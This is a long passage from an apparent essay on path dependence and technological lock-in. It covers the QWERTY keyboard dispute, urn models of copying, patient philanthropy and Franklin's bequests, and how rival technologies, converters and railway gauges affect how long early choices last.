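Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed this claim in *The Fable of the Keys*. They showed that the experiments favouring Dvorak's layout were dubious, and cited studies by ergonomists that found an advantage of at most two to six per cent. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics whom Puffert consulted, estimates about ten per cent. Puffert concludes that QWERTY is probably somewhat worse than the best alternatives, but not by enough to justify retraining everyone.

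Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that one famous victory in a speed contest could have settled the matter for QWERTY, because typists using other layouts won some of the early contests. But David's explanation depended on who was teaching people to type. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists, but Puffert points out that they offered no evidence of this happening in the years that mattered. Their criticism therefore weakens the claim that QWERTY is a bad keyboard much more than the claim that its early history made a difference.

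In a 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. First-degree path dependence does no harm. For example, it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, as long as they all choose the same one. In second-degree path dependence, people end up with something worse than they could have had, but they couldn't have known, or fixing it would cost more than it's worth. In third-degree path dependence, people could have avoided or corrected the mistake at a worthwhile cost, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the third degree a market failure, and they say that nobody has demonstrated a real case of it.

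Puffert offers a possible example of inefficient lock-in. British railways used small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although the historian Peter Scott estimated that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. The railways didn't own many of the wagons, and regulations made them either carry these old wagons at fixed rates or compensate the owners. The problem went away soon after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries. It isn't clear that the case qualifies as inefficient lock-in, because Scott didn't work out whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the institutions.

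David replied that third-degree path dependence is incoherent and that his critics had mistaken what the debate was about. Whether or not he is right that it is incoherent, his critics' test of efficiency isn't the one that matters to somebody who wants lasting influence. Two standards might be equally efficient and still differ in who profits from them, or in how safe they are for people who never get to choose. Causing one to win would then be a lasting influence of some importance, even if an economist would classify it as harmless first-degree path dependence. An early choice is also more influential if a better alternative exists but is too expensive to switch to.

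### Would QWERTY have won anyway?

In his 2013 article *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins*, the economist Neil Kay argued that QWERTY succeeded because it was an excellent solution to the jamming problem. On Sholes's machine, the bars most likely to jam were neighbours in the circular basket underneath the paper. Some letters had to be next to each other, so Kay thinks Sholes chose pairs that rarely occur together in English words.

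*Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, a companion paper by Kay, tests this on the text of *A Tale of Two Cities*. With the QWERTY layout on an 1896 Remington, a pair of letters from neighbouring bars comes up 158 times, or about once every 860 words. An alphabetical layout would have produced 9,649 such pairs, about one every 14 words, and Dvorak's layout 5,099. For a typist in the 1870s, QWERTY was clearly better than either.

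These counts are good evidence that the layout suited the machine, but weaker evidence that it had to win, because they don't show how many other layouts would have avoided jams about as well. If there were many, it was still an accident that the world got this one. The advantage was also disappearing by the time QWERTY became the standard, since manufacturers in the 1890s could build typewriters that didn't need it. A layout that fits the needs of the 1870s and stays in use for 150 years is a fairly clear case of path dependence as David defines it. Kay (2011) used similar letter counts in an earlier study, *Separating Myth from Probability*, and described the evidence as strongly supporting David and Arthur.

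In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) searched for evidence of the inventors' thinking in about 600 letters, patent applications and other documents from the papers of James Densmore, Sholes's business partner. They found only a few minor references to keyboard design. They suggest that the inventors were protecting a trade secret, but the inventors would also have written little about the layout if they didn't think it was especially important. In a letter he typed in November 1872, Densmore wrote that he was getting used to a new arrangement of the keys and that the change "makes but little or no difference". As late as 1877, he and Sholes were discussing new designs that would have altered the layout.

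Kay's work makes it less likely that QWERTY was a poor or arbitrary design, but its success still seems partly contingent. A different layout might have won if someone had taught touch typing on another company's machine first, or if Remington's typewriter business had failed in 1878. The argument is hard to settle because the history of the typewriter happened only once. It has also been unusually heated. Kay cites Arthur's remark, in a 2013 reply to Kay, that QWERTY has become the focus of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy.

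### Early success and hidden quality

With many similar cases instead of one, we can at least measure how strongly early success predicts later success. *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications* (Fourie, 2026) compares how many citations articles had after about two years with how many they had after five to eight years. It covers 1,262 articles published in four economic history journals between 2012 and 2021. Among articles from the same journal and year, those with twice as many early citations had about 72 per cent more citations later.

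Fourie calls this persistence, which in his paper is only a statistical pattern: articles that do well early tend to do well later. That could happen because early citations attract more readers, or because good articles get cited both early and late. Only the first would be path dependence. (The persistence test in earlier sections is stricter than Fourie's usage, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the early event.)

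Fourie tries to separate early luck from article quality using other observable features of each article, such as its topic, its length, its place in the journal and whether its authors work at a prestigious university. These explain only about a fifth of the variation in early citations, and the unexplained part predicts later citations almost as well as the explained part does. We would expect this if early luck reinforces itself, but also if some articles are better in ways his data don't capture, which Fourie says he can't rule out.

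Fourie also looks at the order of articles within an issue, since readers are more likely to notice those near the front. Each position further back is associated with about 5 per cent fewer early citations and 6.5 per cent fewer later ones. But editors choose the order and tend to put articles by more successful authors slightly nearer the front. The pattern remains after Fourie accounts for authors' records, which makes luck a more plausible explanation, although editors may also recognise better articles and place them first.

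Even if all of the persistence came from luck, it would be weaker than in Arthur's model, where the leader's proportional advantage grows without limit after lock-in. Among Fourie's articles, a twofold lead in early citations shrinks to about 1.7 to one, even though the gap in the number of citations usually widens. Fourie thinks the evidence fits a weaker form of path dependence, in which early events influence the outcome without determining it.

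### Experiments that plant a lead

Experimenters can get around the problem of hidden quality by giving someone an early lead at random. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts came close to rerunning history in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

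All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but they ended up with different hits. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th among visitors who couldn't see the download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Success was also more unequal when people could see the counts. Ranking the songs by popularity increased both this inequality and the differences between worlds. Quality still mattered, at least if we measure it by how well a song did with people who couldn't see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

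In an experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) let download counts build up, then turned the chart upside down in some of the worlds, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and the reverse. After that, only real downloads changed the counts. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real. But the very best songs gradually recovered, so the upside-down chart as a whole didn't last. People in those worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the chart led them to music they didn't like.

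These results fit the uneven random walk. A false lead matters most when the alternatives are about equally good, and a large enough difference in quality can overcome it. The results also show that creating a false lead may do some damage to the market itself. But a song takes almost no money or effort to try, and nobody has to relearn a skill to change bands, so we might expect a false lead to last longer for a technology that is hard or expensive to switch away from.

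Early success also breeds further success outside artificial markets. For *Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics* (2014), Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues donated to a random half of 200 projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter that had not yet received any money. Of the projects they donated to, 70 per cent went on to attract other donors, compared with 39 per cent of the rest. Early success also helped when they gave awards to Wikipedia editors, positive ratings to product reviewers and signatures to online petitions.

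Larger gifts did little more than small ones. In Arthur's model, by contrast, every extra adoption before lock-in raises the chance of winning by the same amount, which is 2.5 percentage points if lock-in occurs at a lead of 20 adoptions. One explanation is that a first donation mainly shows strangers that somebody takes a project seriously, and later donations can't do that again. If so, a small push may achieve a lot for its size, but pushing harder isn't enough to secure a decisive lead. The projects also weren't competing to become a single standard, so the experiment shows that a lead can attract support, but not whether it can shut rivals out.

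The best evidence for critics of lock-in comes from the experiment closest to the QWERTY dispute, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). Small groups of people chose repeatedly between two platforms, each of which was more valuable to a member if the right people joined it too. In some versions, the worse platform was the only one available at the start. Across sixty of these contests, no group got stuck on the worse platform.

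This result is striking because an early monopoly is a much larger advantage than five subsidised adoptions. But the participants could see what both platforms would pay, there were few enough of them to move together, and changing platforms didn't require years of training. Liebowitz and Margolis expect people to escape a bad choice under these conditions. An office manager considering a better keyboard in 1895 knew much less about the alternatives and would have had to find typists who could use it.

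## What happens to an early share when the number of users grows exponentially

A technology with a hundred users will have 102,400 after ten doublings, and the first hundred will be about a tenth of one per cent of them. Their preferences, and any early effort to steer the technology, can still matter a great deal by then if newcomers copy the people who came before them, but not if newcomers make up their own minds.

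### The Pólya urn

The standard model of copying is an urn of black and white balls that Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. If the balls are users and the colours are two rival technologies, A and B, then each newcomer looks at one existing user, picked at random, and makes the same choice. A's chance of getting the next user always equals its current share. (Arthur's model is harsher, because every newcomer joins the leader once its lead reaches one of his barriers.)

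If 55 of the first 100 users have A, the next user has a 55 per cent chance of choosing A. A's share becomes 56/101 if they do and 55/101 if they don't. Weighted by their probabilities, these shares average exactly 55 per cent. The same holds at every later step, so A's expected share is still 55 per cent when there are a hundred thousand users. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

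Tracing the copying backwards leads to the same conclusion. Every later user copied somebody, who copied somebody else, and so on back to one of the original hundred. The original users are interchangeable in the model, so each is, on average, the source of a hundredth of all later choices. Their influence isn't diluted, even though they become a tiny fraction of all users.

If a campaign persuades five of the original hundred users to use A instead of B, A's expected share rises by five percentage points and stays there. After ten doublings, that amounts to 5,120 extra users, or 1,024 for each person the campaign persuaded. A campaign that began then would have to persuade 5,120 people for the same effect.

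The actual share can still drift from its expected value, mostly early on, when each new user is a noticeable part of the total. If A starts with 55 of 100 users, its final share is within about five points of 55 per cent roughly two times in three. If each technology starts with a single user, A's final share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Adding balls in batches

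Sidorova (2018), in *Time-Dependent Pólya Urn*, studies a version in which the number of added balls changes from draw to draw, though all the balls added at one draw have the same colour. Say the urn holds τ balls, A's share is x, and the next draw adds σ balls. A's expected share afterwards is

x × (xτ + σ)/(τ + σ) + (1 − x) × xτ/(τ + σ) = x

The σ cancels out, so the share is a martingale however fast the urn grows. But the growth rate strongly affects how far the actual share deviates from its average.

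If each draw doubles the urn, σ equals τ, and the share x becomes (x + 1)/2 with probability x and x/2 otherwise. A technology with 60 per cent of users goes either to 80 per cent or to 30 per cent. To see where this leads, we can follow the quantity x(1 − x), which is largest when the market is evenly split and zero when one technology has everything. Its expected value after a draw is

x × (1 + x)(1 − x)/4 + (1 − x) × x(2 − x)/4 = ¾ × x(1 − x)

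This quantity therefore falls by a quarter, on average, with each doubling, and after ten doublings 6 per cent of it is left. If A started with 60 per cent, the remaining value corresponds to a split of about 98.6 to 1.4, so one technology ends up with nearly all the users. Since A's expected share must still be 60 per cent, A has a 60 per cent chance of being the winner. An early campaign that raises A's share by five percentage points therefore raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

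Sidorova distinguishes between domination, in which one colour's share of the urn approaches 100 per cent, and monopoly, in which the other colour eventually stops being drawn. Which one happens depends on how the batch size grows with the number of draws, n.

| Growth of the batch | Domination | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| No faster than log n | Never | Never |
| Like (log n)², or faster, but slower than e^√n | Possible but not certain | Possible but not certain |
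| Like e^√n, or faster, but slower than exponential | Certain | Possible |
| Exponential or faster | Certain | Certain |

(The first row assumes that the batches grow reasonably smoothly, and "never" and "certain" mean with probability zero and one.) The last row is easiest to understand in the urn that doubles. Pemantle had already proved that one colour dominates when the urn grows this fast. Whenever the losing colour is drawn, its new batch makes up half of the urn. If it kept being drawn, its share could never approach zero, so at some point the draws of that colour must stop. By our arithmetic, if the urn starts evenly split, there is a 58 per cent chance that every later draw has the same colour as the first.

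Few markets would behave like this, because a single choice has to settle what a whole generation of new users gets. A government mandate or a manufacturer that supplies only one version might do that. If newcomers arrive in equally large waves but each independently copies a random user, luck mostly averages out, and exponential growth doesn't produce a monopoly in this model. From a start of 55 A users and 45 B users, A's share would typically end up about 3.5 points above or below 55 per cent, even if the number of users doubled forever.

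Newcomers who choose separately can still produce a monopoly if they favour the leader by more than its share. For example, each newcomer's chance of picking an option might depend on the square of that option's share. Ruszel and Thacker (2022), in *Positive Reinforced Generalized Time-Dependent Pólya Urns via Stochastic Approximation*, prove that one option eventually gets every newcomer under this kind of bias, but their proof doesn't cover batches of newcomers that grow exponentially. When newcomers arrive one at a time, Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, find that the losing options are more likely to collect many users before they stop growing if the bias towards popular options is weak.

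With this sort of bias, an early lead grows on average. If the chance that a new user picks a technology is proportional to the square of its share, a technology with 55 per cent of users attracts about 60 per cent of the next wave. In a market so large that luck hardly matters, ten doublings in the number of users would raise its share to about 99 per cent.

### Newcomers who ignore the existing mix

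The urn model unrealistically assumes that every newcomer copies existing users. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of newcomers choose between A and B by tossing a coin, while the rest copy existing users. If A's share is ten percentage points above an even split, its share among newcomers will average nine points above. When there are as many newcomers as existing users, A's combined share will average 9.5 points above. The expected deviation from an even split therefore shrinks by 5 per cent each time the number of users doubles, leaving 60 per cent of it after ten doublings and 21 per cent after thirty.

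The same calculation works for other proportions:

| Newcomers who ignore the existing mix | Loss per doubling | Left after 10 doublings | Left after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 95% | 86% |
| 10% | 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.1% | About a billionth |

In the last row, early users matter as little as their numbers suggest. Their influence lasts much longer if even half of the newcomers copy, and with 10 per cent independent it has a half-life of about 13.5 doublings. (This resembles a survival per doubling of 0.95, but here the effect gets smaller on average, whereas a survival rate gives the chance that it is still there.)

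If the independent newcomers prefer B, the market drifts towards B with or without an early campaign for A. But the persistence test measures the expected difference between a market that had the campaign and one that didn't, and that difference still shrinks by 5 per cent per doubling. A campaign that moved A from 50 to 55 per cent would leave its share three points higher after ten doublings than it would have been without the campaign. If the market started with a hundred users, three points would then be about 3,070 users, or more than 600 for each of the five the campaign converted.

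In a real market, the 10 per cent stands for new users who would have chosen the same technology if A's and B's user numbers had been swapped. Examples might be a railway company building the first line on an island, which has no neighbours to connect to, or someone who buys a word processor on price and never exchanges files. People with strong opinions don't necessarily count, because they may have got those opinions from earlier users. A cheap adapter that lets the two technologies work together would probably raise the proportion. Experiments can estimate it by changing how popular an option looks, as Salganik and Watts did when they reversed their music chart.

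This model assumes that existing users never reconsider. If they all chose again during each doubling, in the same way as newcomers, the loss would be 10 per cent per doubling, leaving 35 per cent after ten doublings and 4 per cent after thirty. Independent choice also prevents monopoly in the urn that doubles. If one draw in ten is decided by a coin toss instead of the urn's contents, a colour that has almost disappeared still has at least a 5 per cent chance of supplying the next batch, which would restore it to half of the urn.

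### A stake that grows by itself

Money doesn't need anyone to copy it, because its owner can reinvest the returns. If a fund grows at a rate r each year and the economy grows at a rate g, the fund's share of the economy after t years is its initial share multiplied by

((1 + r)/(1 + g))^t

With r at 5 per cent and g at 3 per cent, the share becomes 6.8 times as large in a century. Swapping the two rates shrinks it to about 15 per cent of its original size.

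In *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson proposes a way to influence the distant future. He thinks most attempts to change the world fail because social and physical systems push back towards their usual state. He suggests instead funding a long-lived organisation that invests its assets and spends them much later to support one side in some future conflict. He says that returns on investment have long exceeded economic growth, which would give such an organisation disproportionate influence. He finds it odd that few people seem to try this.

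The economist Philip Trammell makes a case for waiting to give, which he calls patient philanthropy. Interest is partly a reward for postponing consumption, which most people dislike doing. A donor who cares equally about people living now and later doesn't mind the delay, and so earns the reward without the sacrifice. Waiting is worthwhile only if the fund grows faster than the cost of doing good.

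If a fund that began with a millionth of the economy grew at 5 per cent a year while the economy grew at 3 per cent, it would own the whole economy after about 720 years, so the gap between the rates would have to close before then. The fund also has to avoid theft, confiscation and careless trustees. A 1.9 per cent annual chance of losing everything would cancel the advantage of the higher return.

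For someone who wants to influence a technology, the relevant growth rate g is that of the technology. A fund that earns 5 per cent a year grows about 2.7-fold in twenty years. If spending on the technology doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold over the same period, and the ratio of the fund to that spending falls to about a quarter of one per cent of its initial value. The donor would do better to spend early or to own part of the industry.

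### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin tried something close to Hanson's proposal. In his 1789 *Codicil to his Will*, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another century, when it would reach £4,061,000.

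Franklin's arithmetic was right, since money that earns 5 per cent grows about 131-fold in a century, but both funds fell well short. The Boston figures come from two rulings by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, both named *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960 and 1993). The Philadelphia figures come from the history website HistoryNet and a 1990 report in The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Franklin fund to go to city students*.

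| | Franklin's forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £1,000 (about $4,444) | $4,444 | £1,000 |
| After 100 years, before the payout | £131,000 (about $580,000) | About $391,000 | About $100,000 |
| After 200 years | £4,061,000 (about $18 million) | $4.65 million | $2 million to $2.5 million |

Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts the two funds together at $6.5 million in 1991, against a forecast of $36 million.

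In Boston, a small shortfall in the rate of return accounts for much of the gap. The fund grew by about 4.6 per cent a year in its first century and 4.0 per cent in its second. At 5 per cent a year, the roughly $102,000 left after the first payout in 1894 would have grown to nearly $12 million by 1991.

Franklin had assumed there would always be suitable borrowers. In Boston the number of qualified applicants soon fell, and by 1836 less than 6 per cent of the fund was out on loan to tradesmen. The last such loan was made in about 1886. The court said lending declined because borrowers struggled to find guarantors, the economy had changed and there were fewer apprentices. For most of the period from 1827 to 1931, the managers kept the bulk of the money with a life insurance company.

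Other accounts put more of the blame on people. TIME's *Ben's Bad Calculation* says that defaults by borrowers drained the funds in the mid-nineteenth century. Defaults can't explain much in Boston, where hardly any of the money was on loan by then, but they may explain more in Philadelphia. According to HistoryNet, officials also diverted large sums to Philadelphia's public debt and to construction projects in Boston. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* also blames incompetence, lack of interest and graft.

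Even so, Boston's fund grew more than a thousandfold in dollars, despite paying out three quarters of its value halfway through. But its share of the American economy almost certainly fell, because the country's population grew more than sixtyfold over those two centuries, and prices and incomes also rose a great deal.

The courts protected the money better than the managers did. Franklin's descendants sued for it in 1890 and lost, but their suit delayed Boston's first payout, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. In 1958 the state legislature tried to end the Boston trust early and give the money to the technical school built with the first payout. The court refused because it thought Franklin had wanted to benefit later generations as well as young tradesmen. In 1978 it blocked a similar plan to benefit Boston University.

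The two-hundred-year term therefore outlasted the apprenticeships and the loans. But Franklin had little control over how the money was used when the term ended, and he hadn't asked for much. His codicil left the final sums to the cities and states to spend as they wished, "not presuming to carry my views farther". In Philadelphia a committee considered more than 270 proposals before the mayor announced in 1990 that the income would pay for vocational education for high school students, a use Franklin would probably have approved of.

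## When a faster-improving rival displaces an early choice

Copying can preserve an early lead while the number of users doubles many times, but models of copying assume that the alternatives stay equally good. In a fast-changing technology, a newer design often improves faster and takes users from one that nearly everybody has. How soon this happens depends on how much the older design's existing users add to its value, and on whether that design can improve too.

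### A race between users and performance

Suppose an incumbent technology's installed base (its existing users, and the equipment and skills tied to it) makes it worth eight times as much to a buyer as a newcomer with the same performance. The two start with equal performance, and each buyer picks whichever is worth more overall. The newcomer matches the incumbent's value when it performs eight times as well, a lead of three doublings. If the incumbent's performance doubles every 24 months and the newcomer's every 12, the newcomer gains half a doubling a year and needs six years. Over that time, the newcomer's performance improves 64-fold and the incumbent's eightfold.

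If the installed base is worth a factor of B, and the doubling times are in years, the wait is

t = log₂ B / (1/d_rival − 1/d_incumbent)

The table uses this formula for an incumbent that doubles every 24 months. The numbers are illustrative.

| Rival's doubling time | Installed base worth a factor of 2 | Factor of 8 | Factor of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 18 months | 6 years | 18 years | 36 years |
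| 24 months | Never | Never | Never |

If the early choice doubles in performance every 24 months and its rival every 12, an installed base worth a 64-fold performance advantage instead of an 8-fold one only doubles the time the rival needs to overtake it, because 8 is three doublings and 64 is six. Slowing the rival's doubling time from 12 months to 18 triples the wait.

The installed base may also become more valuable while the rival improves. If its value starts at a factor of 8 and doubles every four years, a rival that doubles every 12 months needs 12 years to catch up instead of six. If the base's value doubles every two years, the rival never catches up.

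The incumbent can also copy the rival. Suppose it can match whatever the rival offered two years earlier, without losing its users. A rival that doubles every 12 months is then never more than two doublings ahead, and the incumbent keeps its market. If copying takes four years, the rival still draws level after six years. The incumbent is safe as long as copying takes less time than three of the rival's doublings, which is three years in this example but only one year if the rival doubles every four months.

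An established technology can also get worse. Puffert describes work by Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby on farmers who choose between spraying chemicals and relying partly on pest-eating insects. Sprays drift across fences and kill the useful insects, so farmers tend to do whatever their neighbours do. But pests that evolved resistance to the chemicals, or new pests from elsewhere, have sometimes broken this pattern.

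A company or standard that survives by copying a rival may have to give up much of what it began with. Someone who worked early on to give it a particular feature has lasting influence only if that feature is kept.

### Why buyers wait for each other

So far we have assumed that buyers switch as soon as the rival is worth more to them. But how much it is worth may depend on whether other people switch too, and buyers may all be waiting for each other.

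In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) examined whether the benefits of compatibility can trap an industry in an inferior standard. They found that this can't happen if all the firms have the same preferences and complete information, but it can if their information is incomplete, because a firm that would switch if the others did may not know whether they would follow. They call this excess inertia.

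An installed base makes it more tempting to wait before switching. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner point out that when a changeover has to be gradual, the first people to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. But they also describe the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which people who move to the new standard leave existing users stranded. They may move even when those users lose more than they themselves gain. Timing can matter a great deal, since a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently.

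A later model, in *Dynamic Competition with Network Externalities* (Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel, 2013), adds firms that plan ahead. Two platforms compete in a series of rounds. A buyer's benefit is the platform's quality, plus β times the share of other buyers who join it, minus its price. All buyers are alike, and when it would make sense for them all to join either platform, they choose the one that won the previous round.

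If β is 8 and there is only one round, the previous winner keeps the market unless its rival is better by more than 8. With more rounds, the better platform has a reason to sell at a loss now, because it would earn more from leading later than the worse platform would. If both firms value a dollar of next round's profit at 25 cents today, the advantage the rival needs falls to 5.3 over two rounds and approaches 4 as the number of rounds grows. If they value that dollar at more than 50 cents, any advantage is enough, provided the series is long and has a known end.

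Without a known end, patience can also protect the worse platform. At 75 cents, a platform that is worse by as much as 4 can keep the market forever. If everyone expects it to win back any customers it loses, its rival has no reason to pay to attract them. The better platform could also win under the same conditions, and the model doesn't predict which outcome will occur. Halaburda and colleagues find that if they replace the network effects with switching costs and let firms charge new customers a different price, the better platform wins when firms care enough about the future. The worse platform therefore keeps the market more because of what people expect others to do than because switching is difficult.

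In this version of the model, the quality gap is fixed. If the rival improved faster forever, the gap would eventually exceed β, and the rival would then displace the incumbent however strongly people expected the incumbent to stay ahead. History would determine how long the worse platform stayed in front, perhaps for decades, but its lead would eventually end.

### How long software leaders lasted

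Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win?*, examined 19 markets for personal-computer products, most of them software, using data from between 1982 and 1999. They turned magazine reviews into quality scores and compared these with market shares. The leading product kept its lead for only 3.8 years on average. In 30 of the 34 cases where one brand overtook another in market share, the overtaking brand was already better or had recently become better.

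Microsoft Excel reached the PC in 1987 and was at first worse than the dominant spreadsheet, Lotus. Reviewers rated it higher from 1989, and it overtook Lotus in market share in 1993. WordPerfect also took four years to overtake WordStar after passing it in quality, but Microsoft Word took only two to overtake WordPerfect. The delay was generally shorter for products that people use on their own, such as personal finance software. Network effects seem to have slowed the better products but not stopped them.

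Tellis and colleagues found that a large network could even help the better product win. Their explanation is that some buyers judge quality for themselves, and others copy those buyers. This resembles the urn in which a few newcomers ignore the existing mix, except that here those newcomers all tend to choose the better product.

The results from these markets may not generalise. Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, notes that the data include only products that somebody launched. If companies abandoned good products because they thought the leader's network was unbeatable, the data omit those products and the results overstate how much quality matters. As a counterexample, he cites DOS and its successor, Windows, which had dominated operating systems for more than 25 years although neither was demonstrably better than the alternatives. David Reibstein, in a comment published alongside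 Ratchford's, doubts that the result would hold for products that people upgrade less often.

The counterexample is more damaging than it looks, because Tellis and colleagues counted programs for the PC and for Apple's Macintosh as separate markets. They also counted the change from DOS to Windows as a change of leader, although both came from Microsoft and Windows could run DOS programs. The study therefore shows rapid turnover among programs on a given kind of computer. It provides much less evidence of how often people switched to another kind of computer, where we would expect the installed base to protect an early choice best.

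Later research also narrows the result. In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) studied the American video game industry from 1995 to 2007 and found that quality and network effects both matter, but their strength varies over a product generation. A better rival's success may therefore depend on when it arrives.

Where users have little reason to stay, even a short delay can ruin a leading firm. Steven Shugan, in another of the published comments, gives the example of 3dfx, once the leading maker of video cards. It was several months late with its next generation and went bankrupt. The lead then passed back and forth between two other firms, depending on which released each new generation first.

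### Disk drives and being good enough

The business scholar Clayton Christensen counted 138 firms that entered the market for rigid disk drives between 1956 and 1990, of which 103 failed. New firms took the lead in four of the six generations of drives. In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), Christensen argues that the established leaders were good at developing new components because their most important customers needed them. But by concentrating on those customers, they overlooked new groups of buyers.

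The new generations of drives were often physically smaller. At first they stored too little for the established customers, so the entrants sold them to makers of smaller computers, who cared more about size. The small drives then improved until they stored enough for the older market as well.

A rival like this can win without ever catching up. Suppose both designs double every 24 months (the "never" row of the table) and the rival starts with an eighth of what the main group of buyers needs. If those needs double only every four years, the rival will be good enough after 12 years. It will still be well behind the incumbent, but most buyers will no longer care, and they may prefer it for being smaller or cheaper.

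Christensen built his influential theory of disruptive innovation on this history, but one industry is a small sample for a theory about all industries. The historian Jill Lepore, quoted in Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*, observes that the established firm Seagate was the largest disk-drive company in 1997, the year Christensen's book came out, and that most of the entrants he had celebrated no longer exist. *The innovator's dilemma?*, a thesis held by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, re-examines the years 1986 to 1988 using the same data source as Christensen and concludes that the data don't support his model. Nicholas (2020), who surveys the criticisms, places the work in a period when many scholars used the history of firms and industries to build theories.

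These objections tell us more about whether established companies can survive than about whether early designs do. Seagate survived by moving to smaller drives, but the large drives of the 1960s still disappeared. Drive makers sold mainly to computer manufacturers, who could choose a different drive for each new model, so an old design had little to protect it once a better-suited one was available.

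### Converters

In the race, an installed base worth a factor of 8 held off a rival for six years. If a cheap device let people use the rival with most of their old equipment, the advantage might shrink to a factor of 2, and the wait to two years. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn (1988), in *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution*, use the term "gateway technologies" for devices like this, which let otherwise incompatible systems work together.

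Their main example is the early electricity industry. Thomas Edison's companies supplied direct current, which was expensive to send over long distances at the voltages customers used. Alternating current could travel much further, but many city districts already had motors and wiring for direct current. The rotary converter, which turns one kind of current into the other, let utilities generate alternating current in large distant plants and convert it for the old districts, so they could change how they produced electricity without waiting for every customer to replace a motor.

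The converter helped alternating current win, but it also helped parts of the direct-current system survive. New York's utility supplied direct current to some customers in Manhattan until 2007, 125 years after Edison opened his first station there. An early actor's influence can last longer in some parts of a system than in others, because a gateway such as the converter can speed up the end of one part and prolong another.

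Software can also act as a converter, and it becomes more practical as computers get faster. A program contains instructions for a particular family of processors. A translator can run it on a different family, but more slowly, because translation uses computing power. If translated programs run at a third of full speed, a computer three times as fast as the old one will run them as quickly as the old one did. If speed doubles every two years, computers become three times as fast in a little over three years.

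Apple has used this method three times. It moved the Macintosh from Motorola's 68000 family of processors to the PowerPC in 1994, to Intel's processors in 2006, and to chips of its own design in 2020. Each time, it supplied software that could run most existing programs on the new machines, so people could switch before developers had rewritten everything. Apple controlled both the computer and the operating system and could stop selling the old machines. That removed much of the uncertainty Farrell and Saloner worry about, since buyers and developers knew everyone else would be moving too.

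In 2012 Microsoft released Windows RT, a version of Windows for the Arm processors common in phones and tablets. It could not run existing desktop programs, so buyers gave up the main advantage of having Windows. The following year Microsoft wrote off about $900 million on the tablet it had made for the system, though the tablet had other problems, so incompatibility may not explain the whole loss.

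The firm with the larger installed base has a reason to prevent conversion. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, argue that entry is hard once a market of incompatible networks has tipped to monopoly. They think firms probably choose incompatibility too often, because it tends to be more profitable for dominant firms, and they favour public policies encouraging compatibility. An early decision to publish a format's details or keep them secret may therefore affect how long the other early decisions last.

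### Why interfaces outlast components

Stephenson's gauge is still in use, although none of the gauge-specific equipment that railways used in the early nineteenth century is. Puffert's explanation is that replacement wagons have to fit the existing track, and replacement track has to fit the existing wagons. If a railway replaced 4 per cent of its wagons each year, the other 96 per cent would still fit the old gauge, so no year would be convenient for changing it.

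The gauge is an interface, a rule about how parts fit together. A component is usually easier to change than an interface because nothing else has to change with it. A railway could buy a much more powerful locomotive without consulting anybody, as long as its wheels were the right distance apart. The old gauge therefore lasted through nearly two centuries of improvement in the trains that ran on it. It would have been much harder to keep if fast trains had needed a wider track, as some engineers believed in the 1830s.

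Railways sometimes changed gauge, but usually to match their neighbours. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s. As long-distance traffic grew, railways cooperated on a common standard, and in 1886 companies across the South moved one rail inwards by three inches on more than 11,000 miles of track, almost all of it within two days. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its broad gauge until 1892. According to Puffert, wherever such differences have ended, the gauge adopted was one of the earliest, so early choices still influence the gauge used in every significant part of the world.

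Waiting can make switching too expensive. Spain's separate railway gauge became more of a nuisance as its economy joined the rest of Europe's, but Puffert reports an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion, which ruled it out. Since 1992, Spain has built most of its high-speed lines to the standard gauge and used trains with adjustable wheels to pass between the two networks. This large new investment let the country choose again without rebuilding the old lines.

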